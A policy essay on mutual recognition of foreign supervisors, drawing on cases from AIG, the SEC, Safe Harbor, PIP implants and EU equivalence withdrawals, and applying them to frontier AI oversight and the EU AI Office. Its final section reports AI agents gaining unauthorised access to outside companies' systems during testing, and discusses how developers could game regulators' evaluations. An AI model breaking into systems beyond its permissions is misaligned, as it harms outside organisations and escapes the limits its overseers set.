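The OTS's acting director, Scott Polakoff, admitted at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2009) that the agency "should have, in 2004, stopped this book of business". He said his examiners were qualified and understood the models, but failed to foresee how much cash AIG might need. The U.S. Treasury was harsher, telling Congress that nobody was adequately aware of what was happening at AIG, despite its many supervisors.

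French officials also oversaw part of the business directly, because AIG sold many of its swaps through Banque AIG, a bank that France regulated. AIG did this because it helped European banks reduce the capital they had to hold. Suppose a bank had to hold capital worth 8 per cent of its $920 million of loans, or $73.6 million. If Banque AIG insured the loans, the first Basel standard let the bank treat them as a claim on another bank, which generally counted for only a fifth as much, so the requirement fell to about $14.7 million. Banque AIG passed the risk on to AIG Financial Products through matching contracts.

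At the end of 2007 these capital-saving swaps covered $379 billion of loans, 72 per cent of the subsidiary's credit default swaps. Polakoff told the House hearing that the Commission Bancaire looked at this part of the business. The French authority was therefore relying on the OTS to supervise the group, while the OTS pointed to the French for most of the swaps. These swaps needed little collateral and did not cause the crisis. But if AIG had gone bankrupt instead of being rescued by the United States, the European banks that had bought them could suddenly have needed much more capital.

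A foreign regulator could have exposed the weakness by starting with AIG's most dangerous business and asking what the Office of Thrift Supervision was legally responsible for there, who examined that business, and what changes the agency had ever forced it to make. The size of AIG's savings bank alone should have prompted those questions.

A frontier developer could do something similar by presenting CAISI as its general supervisor, even though CAISI tests mainly for national security risks. No developer is known to have done this.

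### What European supervisors checked

In February 2008, seven months before AIG's rescue, two committees of European supervisors advised the European Commission on American oversight. *IWCFC and CEBS advice to the EU Commission* (2008) found that all five American supervisors the committees could assess, including the Office of Thrift Supervision and the SEC, were equivalent, "notwithstanding limited caveats".

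The committees were right to add a caveat about the OTS, which had no standard capital requirement for the groups it supervised and judged each one separately. They told national authorities to find out what the agency required of a particular group before accepting OTS supervision. But they did not think the problem serious enough to change their general conclusion, and they had no concerns about the agency's enforcement powers.

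The committees' main evidence was a questionnaire that the American agencies filled in about themselves. The committees also asked follow-up questions, surveyed European supervisors and had the Americans check the facts. The survey asked whether the Americans cooperated well and shared information, and the answers were very positive, but a regulator that does both can still miss a dangerous business. The committees also concentrated on what had changed since an earlier assessment in 2004, so any mistake in that assessment could easily have gone uncorrected.

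They were stricter about insurance. They declined to make a general finding on US state insurance supervisors, partly because nobody had assessed how the 50 states applied their shared model rules in practice. Applying the same standard to the OTS would have required them to look at how it supervised an actual group.

GAO's *Financial Market Regulation* (2007), a domestic review published two months after the French decision, was also fairly reassuring. It found that the OTS, the SEC and the Federal Reserve were generally meeting international criteria for supervising whole groups. GAO had reviewed examination documents and interviewed officials and firms, so access to documents did not guarantee that a reviewer would spot the danger. GAO did note that many of the OTS's large, complex firms were mainly in businesses other than savings banking. It also criticised all three agencies for lacking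 specific objectives and ways to measure whether group supervision worked.

The FDA later set a more demanding standard by observing audits of European drug inspectors. European financial supervisors could likewise have asked to observe an examination of one or two American groups.

### A programme built to satisfy Europe

Under the EU's directive, five big American investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) faced significant restrictions on their European operations because no American agency supervised the groups as a whole. The SEC regulated their brokerage companies.

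American officials were already discussing the EU's directive on financial conglomerates seven months before its adoption, when Nazareth (2002) addressed the draft before a House committee in *Testimony Concerning Certain Pending Proposals by the European Commission*. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Viñuales (2006), in *The International Regulation of Financial Conglomerates*, concluded that the SEC did so largely in response to the directive, giving American groups a way to avoid European regulation, particularly by Britain's FSA. The OTS also set up a special unit around that time for its international groups, including AIG.

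Firms also had reason to join because a member's brokerage company could calculate its required capital with its own models instead of the SEC's standard method. In return, the parent company agreed to let the SEC inspect the group and to maintain a capital ratio of at least 10 per cent. The programme was voluntary because Congress had given the SEC no specific power to regulate these parent companies.

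The programme did let American officials see parts of the investment banks that nobody had supervised before, and European pressure helped bring that about. In this respect, recognition worked as its supporters hope, by encouraging another country to improve its oversight. But a government that needs foreign approval by a deadline also has a reason to finish the rules before it has the staff and experience to apply them.

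The SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined the programme after Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008 and JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the SEC had approved four of the five firms before completing their inspections. Two of those firms had not yet answered the inspectors' letter about the problems found. SEC managers said they had discussed the issues with the firms and were comfortable with the answers.

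Bear Stearns joined the programme in November 2005. The SEC inspected its group-wide risk management when it applied, but never again. About 13 SEC staff, in teams of three, monitored the firms in the programme, mainly through meetings and financial reports. The programme's rules required outside auditors to report on each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do this instead. When the SEC moved responsibility for inspections from one office to another in 2007, the new office did not follow up the old one's findings, and each office thought the other was responsible for doing so.

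SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns had more mortgage securities than its own limits allowed, borrowed heavily and sometimes had risk managers with little expertise in mortgages, but they did not make it reduce its holdings or its debt. The Inspector General did not claim that these failings had caused the collapse. Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so stricter enforcement of those requirements alone would not have saved it.

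The programme ended in September 2008. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Christopher Cox said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the firms' freedom to leave and the SEC's lack of legal authority. Those weaknesses explain why officials might have been reluctant to press a firm hard, but not why they approved firms before finishing inspections. The Inspector General recommended that the SEC complete inspections before approving firms in future, but the responsible SEC division disagreed.

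The European committees had judged the same programme much more favourably. In February 2008 they dropped their earlier reservations about the SEC because it had supervised groups for more than two years and European authorities' experience had been positive overall. They also listed the SEC's power to withdraw a firm's membership among its enforcement powers. They could have tested the programme by asking when the SEC approved each firm, when the inspectors finished, and when they last came back. Those dates would have shown how little inspection had taken place. A host could also wait until a new regime had completed a full round of inspections before relying on it.

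Viñuales warned that a finding of equivalence may depend heavily on the agencies' bargaining power, which makes an AI version of the programme plausible. If the EU offered easier access to developers with an equivalent home supervisor, Washington could combine CAISI's testing agreements with the White House's voluntary framework and call the result supervision, even though developers could still refuse a test. This is an inference from the SEC's history, and the American government has not proposed such a scheme.

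### False claims of membership

The US Safe Harbor for personal data relied on companies to certify their own compliance. From 2000, an American company could join and receive personal data from the EU by certifying to the Department of Commerce each year that it followed seven privacy principles. The department did not check whether the certifications were true. If a company broke its promise or falsely claimed to be a member, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue it for deceiving the public.

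Galexia, an Australian consultancy, compared companies' claims with the official list for its 2008 study *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members after Galexia removed duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed memberships. Just 348 of these met the most basic requirements, which included giving people an independent way to resolve complaints. Galexia also found 206 companies that falsely claimed on their websites to be members, some for years.

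The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, nine years after the arrangement began. In November 2013 the European Commission criticised how the system worked and called for changes. Two months later the FTC announced settlements with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that still claimed membership after letting it lapse. Another 13 companies settled in August 2015, shortly before the EU's highest court ended the arrangement. The settlements generally prohibited further false claims but imposed no fine, so companies risked little by falsely claiming membership.

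Private certification was not a reliable check either. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. Some of those seals were for Safe Harbor. A European customer could therefore have seen both a membership claim and a seal when nobody had recently checked either.

Galexia exposed the false claims without any legal powers, by reading websites and comparing them with a public list. European authorities could have done this every year at little cost. To find the 761 current members that failed the basic requirements, investigators also had to read members' policies and check whether a customer could actually make a complaint.

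AI developers could make similar claims about the EU's Code of Practice. In 2025 xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so a customer who heard that a company had "signed the Code" might overestimate what it had promised. A developer could also advertise an outside evaluation of an old model while selling a new one. Neither example shows that a developer has deceived a regulator, but a host country could guard against both with a public register of which commitments apply to each model and until when.

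### Swaps without a guarantee

A company can also escape a rule by changing its legal structure. After the financial crisis, American regulators worried that a US bank might have to cover its foreign affiliate's losses. AIG had shown how this could happen, because it had guaranteed all the obligations of its subsidiary AIG Financial Products. So in 2013 the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, issued guidance that applied some of its rules to certain foreign trades if an American parent guaranteed the affiliate.

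Suppose a US bank's London affiliate made a swap with a German dealer. American rules on trading and clearing could apply if the parent in New York guaranteed the affiliate's debts, but without that guarantee the affiliate and the dealer could avoid those rules, even if the same traders agreed the same terms. Several of the largest US banks responded by removing the guarantees. Reuters reported in 2015 that some parts of the American swaps market had lost about 95 per cent of their trading volume in less than two years. Much of the business continued abroad under European rules.

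The banks had a reasonable defence, because some risk had moved out of the United States. Without a guarantee, the German dealer had no contractual right to collect from the American parent. But a parent may rescue an affiliate it has no duty to save, to keep its own customers from panicking. In 2007 Bear Stearns lent money to a troubled hedge fund it managed, and eventually took over much of the fund's portfolio and wrote down its value.

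The CFTC could have looked at consolidated accounts, which combine the results of a parent and the companies it controls. An affiliate in those accounts can hurt the parent with or without a guarantee. The CFTC took this approach in its 2016 collateral rules, which covered foreign affiliates whose results an American parent included in its own. In 2020 it adopted a narrower test for other rules, and that test largely exempted affiliates of banking groups that the Federal Reserve supervised. This was another kind of recognition, because the CFTC was relying on a different American agency to watch the group.

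Recognition for AI could invite similar restructuring. This is also an inference, but the restructuring would require only ordinary corporate paperwork. If a host country's rules applied only to the company that signed contracts with local customers, a developer could sell its model through an independent reseller with few staff and little money, or through an affiliate too small for the rules to cover. California addresses part of this problem by including affiliates' revenue when it determines whether a developer exceeds its $500 million threshold. A host could go further and place duties on whoever trains the model and can change its safeguards.

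### A factory prepared for visitors

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier acting as a notified body under EU law, had approved PIP's quality system. That approval allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU, so health authorities in Britain and Spain were relying on TÜV Rheinland's assessment of a factory in France.

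According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared misleading records before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors reviewed the quality system but did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. Like Boeing with its software, PIP controlled what the people checking it could see.

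The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. In 2000 the FDA had already found numerous departures from good manufacturing practice at PIP's factory, although its findings concerned implants filled with salt water. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

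An unannounced visit might have caught staff using the wrong silicone. Inspectors could also have checked purchase records. If a factory makes 1,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, but its invoices show purchases of only 100 kilograms of medical gel, inspectors should ask what the other 200 kilograms are. A laboratory could also have tested implants bought from hospitals, since PIP's staff could not have prepared those for an inspection.

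The German woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that checking invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years, and to test samples.

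An AI developer could stage an inspection by giving officials a specially prepared version of its model. A documented case involves a public leaderboard rather than a regulator. In April 2025 Meta publicised the high score of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, where users compare chatbots' answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. Meta had labelled the tested version experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

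A developer might do this to a government, though this is an inference. To guard against it, officials could buy ordinary access to the model under another name, repeat the questions from the official test, and look for differences too large to be chance. They could also borrow the idea of checking PIP's invoices by comparing the computing power a developer paid for with the training runs it reported. A large gap could have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or serving customers, but officials would know which records to ask for next.

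## Why was recognition withdrawn, and what happened next?

A host country that finds it has trusted the wrong supervisor can withdraw its recognition. This possibility is also supposed to keep the home country's standards up between reviews. The European Union has withdrawn recognition several times, though usually for reasons other than fraud or a failed firm. It stopped recognising five countries' rules on credit ratings because its own rules had changed, and it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a treaty dispute. Its highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The EU also wants to depend less on British clearing houses, but it has twice extended its recognition of them because its banks needed them.

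### Credit ratings: the EU changed its own rules

In 2012 the European Commission found the credit rating rules of nine jurisdictions equivalent to the EU's. The next year the EU tightened its own rules. For example, it banned an agency from rating any company that owned more than 10 per cent of the agency. Other countries had until 1 June 2018 to match the tighter rules.

Australia's case is typical. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019) records ESMA's advice in November 2017 that Australian law did not meet the new standard. The law still met every condition the EU had set in 2012, and the Commission thought its protection of confidential information was credible. But it had no equivalent of the 10 per cent rule, and Australian agencies could substantially change their rating methods without first consulting the market.

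The Commission published draft repeals for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore on 11 June 2019 and took comments until 9 July, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission Updates Credit Rating Agencies Regulation Equivalence Decisions* (2019). The Commission adopted the repeals on 29 July, and the Australian one took effect 20 days after publication. By then Australian law had not matched the EU's for six years, and the deadline had passed 14 months earlier.

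The repeals changed very little in practice. A&O Shearman's *EU Credit Rating Equivalence Decisions Repealed for Some; Reaffirmed for Others* (2019) explains that no agency from the five countries had obtained the ESMA certificate required for this route. Agencies could still reach European customers through endorsement by an affiliate in the EU. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore will continue to be* (2019), Singapore's regulator announced on the day of the repeal that agencies there already used endorsement and would continue to do so.

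The Commission may have cared more about the signal the withdrawal sent. MercoPress (2019) reported that its vice-president, Valdis Dombrovskis, called the decision "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence". Lawyers took it as a warning to Britain, which was about to leave the EU. But the Commission took no real risk, since no European bank lost a rating it had been using.

The United States, Japan and Mexico had agencies with certificates, and all three countries kept their equivalence. Governments may be more willing to update their laws when their own companies benefit, but Hong Kong also kept its equivalence and had no certified agency.

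The EU's five-year grace period gave foreign legislatures a fair chance to act, but it would be much too long for AI. Suppose a host country had accepted California's incident-reporting rules and then decided that developers should also report a kind of failure those rules did not cover. If it waited five years for California to follow, people would use several generations of models in the meantime. The host could instead keep recognising California's rules and require developers to report the new kind of failure directly.

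### Swiss stock exchanges: recognition as a bargaining tool

EU law generally requires European investment firms to trade shares on an EU exchange or on a foreign one that the EU has found equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission recognised Swiss exchanges for one year, and it later extended this by six months. Any further extension would depend on the Swiss government's "full, final and clear endorsement" of a draft treaty on Switzerland's wider relations with the EU, according to Mondaq's *The Future Of The EU Equivalence Assessment For Swiss Trading Venues*. The Swiss government asked for clarifications instead, and recognition lapsed on 30 June 2019, although the Commission had not found that Swiss supervision had worsened.

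Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure in November 2018. From 1 July 2019, it prohibited exchanges in the EU from offering trading in certain Swiss companies' shares. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019) had announced the ban four days earlier. The EU's requirement did not cover shares that hardly traded inside the EU, so once Switzerland had stopped EU trading in these shares, European firms could lawfully buy them in Zurich.

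More than 300 Swiss shares left EU exchanges, which had handled about 30 per cent of turnover in Swiss shares, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far* (2019). The trading moved to the main Swiss exchange, SIX. SIX's president later said its market share had risen from 70 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president*.

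Investors did not suffer much at first. The think tank Bruegel concluded soon afterwards that the loss of equivalence had left the Swiss exchange neither better nor worse off. For shares in small and medium-sized Swiss companies, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly between June and September 2019. On shares worth 10,000 francs, it fell from 20.40 francs to 18.90, based on figures in The Trade's *The only game in town*.

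Other drawbacks took longer to appear. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Look back* mentions higher average fees at some Swiss venues and complications in cross-border mergers. Swiss companies could also no longer list their shares both at home and in the EU. According to Mason's *EU row with Bern* (2019), SIX's own chief executive worried that the dispute would eventually reduce investment in Switzerland.

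Switzerland lifted its countermeasure against the EU on 1 May 2025, after the EU had changed the trading rule behind it. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) shows that Switzerland had not regained equivalence and was still asking for it. Within weeks of the withdrawal in 2019, Chris Bates, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, had judged that the Commission's attempt to make Switzerland give way had failed, as quoted in FIA's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019).

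Using recognition this way also weakens it as a safety tool. A country that loses recognition because its supervisors were careless knows what to fix, but Swiss supervisors could have done nothing to regain it. Switzerland could at least retaliate, because it controlled the home market for its companies' shares. In a dispute over AI, the developer's home country would have that kind of control. When the US government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, it showed that it could cut off a host country faster than the host could replace the models.

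### Personal data: a court intervened

The EU's Court of Justice ended two data arrangements after complaints by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to American surveillance practices that did not meet European standards for privacy and redress. The court's reasoning was more specific in the second ruling.

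The court's ruling of 6 October 2015 concerned Safe Harbor, the self-certification scheme for American companies. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected. The court drew on the Commission's own findings after those disclosures. It objected that American laws gave officials general access to the content of people's communications, and that Europeans had no legal means of seeing or correcting the data that American authorities held about them.

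The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The United States had added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. On 16 July 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against American authorities in court. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office was not independent enough and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

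Neither ruling included a transition period. After the 2015 ruling, national data protection authorities delayed coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016, but in 2020 they offered no grace period. Companies nevertheless kept sending data. Most relied on standard contractual clauses, terms written by the Commission that commit the foreign recipient to protecting the data to European standards. The court upheld these clauses in 2020, but it required companies to check whether local law would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If so, they had to add protection, such as encryption, or stop the transfer.

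That put companies in a difficult position, because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the United States under such contracts, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Two months later the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, which gave companies a new legal basis for transfers. The rulings created a lot of legal work for companies and led to Meta's fine, but they did not stop the flow of data that the court had found unsafe. Each time, they pushed the United States to offer Europeans somewhat better remedies.

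Under the new framework, Europeans can take complaints about surveillance to the Data Protection Review Court, which President Biden created within the Department of Justice by executive order. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (*Case C-703/25 P*, 2025), he disputes whether the review court is independent and whether it was properly established by law. He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval and that the president can secretly update the permitted purposes.

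By 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled and more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The framework had faced another problem since 29 June, when the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework, and the European Commission had cited FTC members' protection from dismissal when it found American safeguards adequate.

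Schrems's organisation, noyb, wrote to the Commission the next day. In *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (noyb, 2026), Schrems asked for an orderly repeal with transition periods, to spare companies the "compliance cliff" they faced in 2015 and 2020, and announced plans to sue if necessary. A month later, in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affected the framework.

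Officials on both sides have been calmer. Duball reported that Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect because the FTC could still punish companies that broke their promises. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and noted that the ruling did not affect standard contractual clauses. The lawyers Propp and Swire also rejected the idea that the ruling undid the system for complaints about surveillance.

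The FTC has kept its powers, as Greenstein says. But the European Commission must also consider whether the foreign supervisor is independent, and an agency can lose its independence without losing any powers. The Commission is not due to evaluate the framework again until 2027 (Euronews, 2025), so the next decision may again come from a court.

American oversight of AI would struggle to pass the same test. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce and has never had the protection the FTC once had. A host country that insisted on an independent home supervisor would have to find one at the state level, since *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's control of federal agencies.

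### British clearing houses: too important to drop

Britain copied the EU's rules on clearing houses into its own law when it left the EU, and the Bank of England kept supervising the same companies. The European Commission found this regime equivalent to the EU's, but it did not want European banks to depend so heavily on London. According to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), a single British clearing house handles more than 90 per cent of cleared euro interest rate derivatives traded outside exchanges. That clearing house is LCH. Many of the contracts are swaps, in which one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market.

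The Commission therefore recognised British clearing houses only for a limited time. Its September 2020 decision ran until June 2022. In 2021 a working group looked at how to move the business to the EU, and the Commission concluded that June 2022 was too soon. It extended recognition to June 2025, and then to 30 June 2028. Each decision was meant to give European firms time to reduce their dependence on British clearing houses, but firms that expected another extension had little reason to pay for an early move. Huw Jones of Reuters reported in December 2021 that the EU had had little success persuading banks to move their clearing to Frankfurt.

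Moving is expensive because a clearing house collects collateral, known as margin, against a trader's possible losses, and gains on one trade can offset losses on another held there. Suppose a French bank has one group of swaps that would lose €100 million if interest rates rose sharply, and another that would gain €90 million. If both groups are in London, the bank's net risk is €10 million. If the second group moves to Frankfurt, the London clearing house needs protection against a €100 million loss if rates rise, and the Frankfurt one against a loss of about €90 million if rates fall. The bank now has to provide collateral against €190 million of possible losses, although its overall position has not changed.

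In its full assessment in 2021, ESMA weighed this loss of offsetting among other costs and decided not to recommend ending recognition of LCH's swap service. But ESMA (2021) also warned that EU authorities might be unable to get information or intervene in time if a British clearing house were failing. It asked for stronger powers and for incentives to move business to the EU.

The EU adopted such an incentive in 2024. Large users of certain British clearing services must now keep an active account at an EU clearing house, and those with more than €6 billion of the relevant contracts must clear a representative selection of trades there. By February 2026, about 500 firms had reported that the rule applied to them, according to ESMA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026). Some smaller firms had moved all their positions to the EU, while the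 larger banks kept substantial business in London.

Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the British clearing houses' share of the margin that European clearing members provided fell from 58 to 51 per cent. ESMA found that the fall came mainly from higher margin in the EU, not lower margin in Britain. For example, if members had €58 billion in Britain and €42 billion in the EU, an increase in the EU figure to €56 billion would lower Britain's share to 51 per cent without reducing the members' exposure to London.

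The Commission can legally revoke its decision at any time. But British clearing houses still handled more than 90 per cent of the business in some of the products concerned, so it could hardly do so suddenly without harming the banks it wants to protect.

### What a host could withdraw from a model it depends on

| | Trigger | Notice | Time from defect to withdrawal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
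| Credit ratings | EU tightened its rules in 2013 | Five years to catch up; seven weeks from draft to repeal, then 20 days | Six years from the change in EU law; 14 months from the deadline | Almost none |
| Swiss exchanges | No Swiss endorsement of a treaty | Expiry date set six months ahead | No defect in supervision | Loss of EU trading and listings; higher fees at some venues |
| Data transfers to the US | Court rulings on surveillance | None in either ruling | About two years after Snowden's disclosures; four years after Privacy Shield began | Legal work, uncertainty and a €1.2 billion fine |
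| British clearing houses | Britain left the EU | Expiry moved from 2022 to 2025, then 2028 | No withdrawal | Continued dependence; cost of running extra accounts |

When the EU did withdraw recognition, the people affected usually had an alternative. Rating agencies used endorsement, share traders went to Zurich, and companies sent data under contractual clauses. The United States could likewise suspend imports of Brazilian beef in a day because Americans had plenty of other beef to buy. European banks, however, had no comparable alternative to LCH.

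The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy* (2026) asked what would happen to the thousands of European organisations that rely on American cloud providers if the legal basis for data transfers failed. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on one foreign AI model would be in a similar position. If Rwanda threatened to ban Claude under those conditions, Anthropic would have good reason to doubt the threat, because a ban would affect Rwandan patients the same day while the company would lose only a small part of its revenue.

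Rwanda could more credibly threaten a smaller step. It could freeze new uses of the model while existing ones continued, or bar it from one dangerous task, such as suggesting drug doses, while still letting it draft letters. It could also stop relying on American oversight without stopping the service. Anthropic would then have to satisfy Rwandan requirements directly, for example by supplying test results that Rwanda had previously left to American officials. This would work only if Rwandan law contained such requirements and Rwanda had staff who could apply them.

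A host would need a working alternative to make a larger threat believable. Suppose a group of hospitals uses Claude to summarise 1,000 patient records a day, and its staff could do 300 by hand. If the health ministry withdrew the model overnight, 700 records a day would go unsummarised. If a second supplier already handled 100 records a day and could expand to 700 within a week, the ministry could set a withdrawal date one week ahead and all the records would still be summarised. The EU's active accounts are based on the same idea. A backup model that no nurse has tried would be little help in a crisis, as would an account that a bank has opened but never used.

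Switching AI models should be easier than moving swaps, since a hospital has no offsetting positions to lose. The hospital would still have to test the new model on its own cases, reconnect its software and retrain staff. The ministry could also keep a downloadable model on its own computers, where no foreign company or government could switch it off. But the ministry would then be responsible for the model's safety and need people to run it. The backup might also make some of the same mistakes as the model it replaced.

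Switching providers is harder once users depend on one. The EU began requiring active accounts only after its banks had built up huge positions in London, and the largest banks have moved least. A health ministry could require a second supplier in its first contract, before clinics had organised their work around one model. It could then practise the switch once a year, starting with a few clinics for a day, and measure how much work stopped. This preparation would also protect patients if the developer or the American government cut off the service first.

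## Can host regulators check a foreign AI model for themselves?

A host country that cannot easily withdraw a foreign model has more reason to inspect it. The European Union is better placed to try than most hosts, because it has a large market and a law that lets its officials demand access to models. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission, has had this power since 2 August 2026. By then it already had a serious case to consider, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

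### What the AI Office can demand

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the European Commission's main powers under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and request corrections (Article 93), which can include withdrawing the model from the EU market. It can evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. It can fine a developer for breaking the main rules, ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

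The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Its request must specify the access, set a deadline and suit the purpose of the evaluation. The developer may not then obstruct the tests, for example by limiting testers to a few questions an hour. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

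The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs of the tests. A developer that could read the testers' questions might train its model before the next round to answer them well, much as staff at the implant maker PIP hid their cheap silicone because they knew when inspectors were coming. Switching off the logs makes this harder, but testers would still have to check that they had the same version of the model as the public.

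In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens a formal case, and can keep a model off the market. But it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, so an emergency order would be harder to justify if a model looked dangerous but its developer had complied with the Act. The countries that grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 did not have to show that Boeing had broken any rule.

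A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted documents in the file, but they may not share them with the developer.

Before the SEC accepted British oversight of swap dealers, Britain's regulator had to assure the SEC that no law would block its access to the dealers' records. The European Commission's regulation requires no such assurance from a developer's home government, so an American order could keep the AI Office from accessing a model it has a legal right to test.

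### Who would do the testing

The EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If evaluating one model took six people three months, the unit could finish 24 evaluations a year, but only if none of its staff spent time investigating incidents or reading developers' safety policies. By comparison, the American office that oversaw Boeing's safety approvals had 45 staff and could not keep up with the work from that one manufacturer.

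The Commission can also appoint independent experts, through an open call or directly from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 advisers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the Commission says most of them work in universities. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, to advise it on testing and other scientific work.

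The people who know frontier models best may have trouble qualifying as independent experts. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, which has staff inside Anthropic, and the assessors working with OpenAI all have such agreements. The rule doesn't bar them outright, and the reason for it is sound, since an assessor that wants to keep its access has an incentive to go easy on the developer. But the EU may have to choose between experts with recent experience inside a frontier developer and experts with no ties to one.

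Even with enough staff, the AI Office would often have to judge a model by standards the developer chose. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test didn't show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If a model completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, failed 50 and refused 20, OpenAI's method would give it a score of 50 per cent, while counting refusals as failures would give it 30 per cent.

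OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. But a regulator comparing two developers' scores could easily mistake a difference in counting for a difference in danger. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements and require developers to explain each one. The AI Office could do this without deciding which method was right, and would need far fewer people than for a testing programme.

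### How the EU learned of the summer incidents

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models with internet access.

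The AI Office would have been very unlikely to discover Anthropic's incidents by testing the models itself. There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If it had run 1,000 tests exactly like Anthropic's, it would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. The evidence was in the company's records, so the power to demand documents mattered more here than testing.

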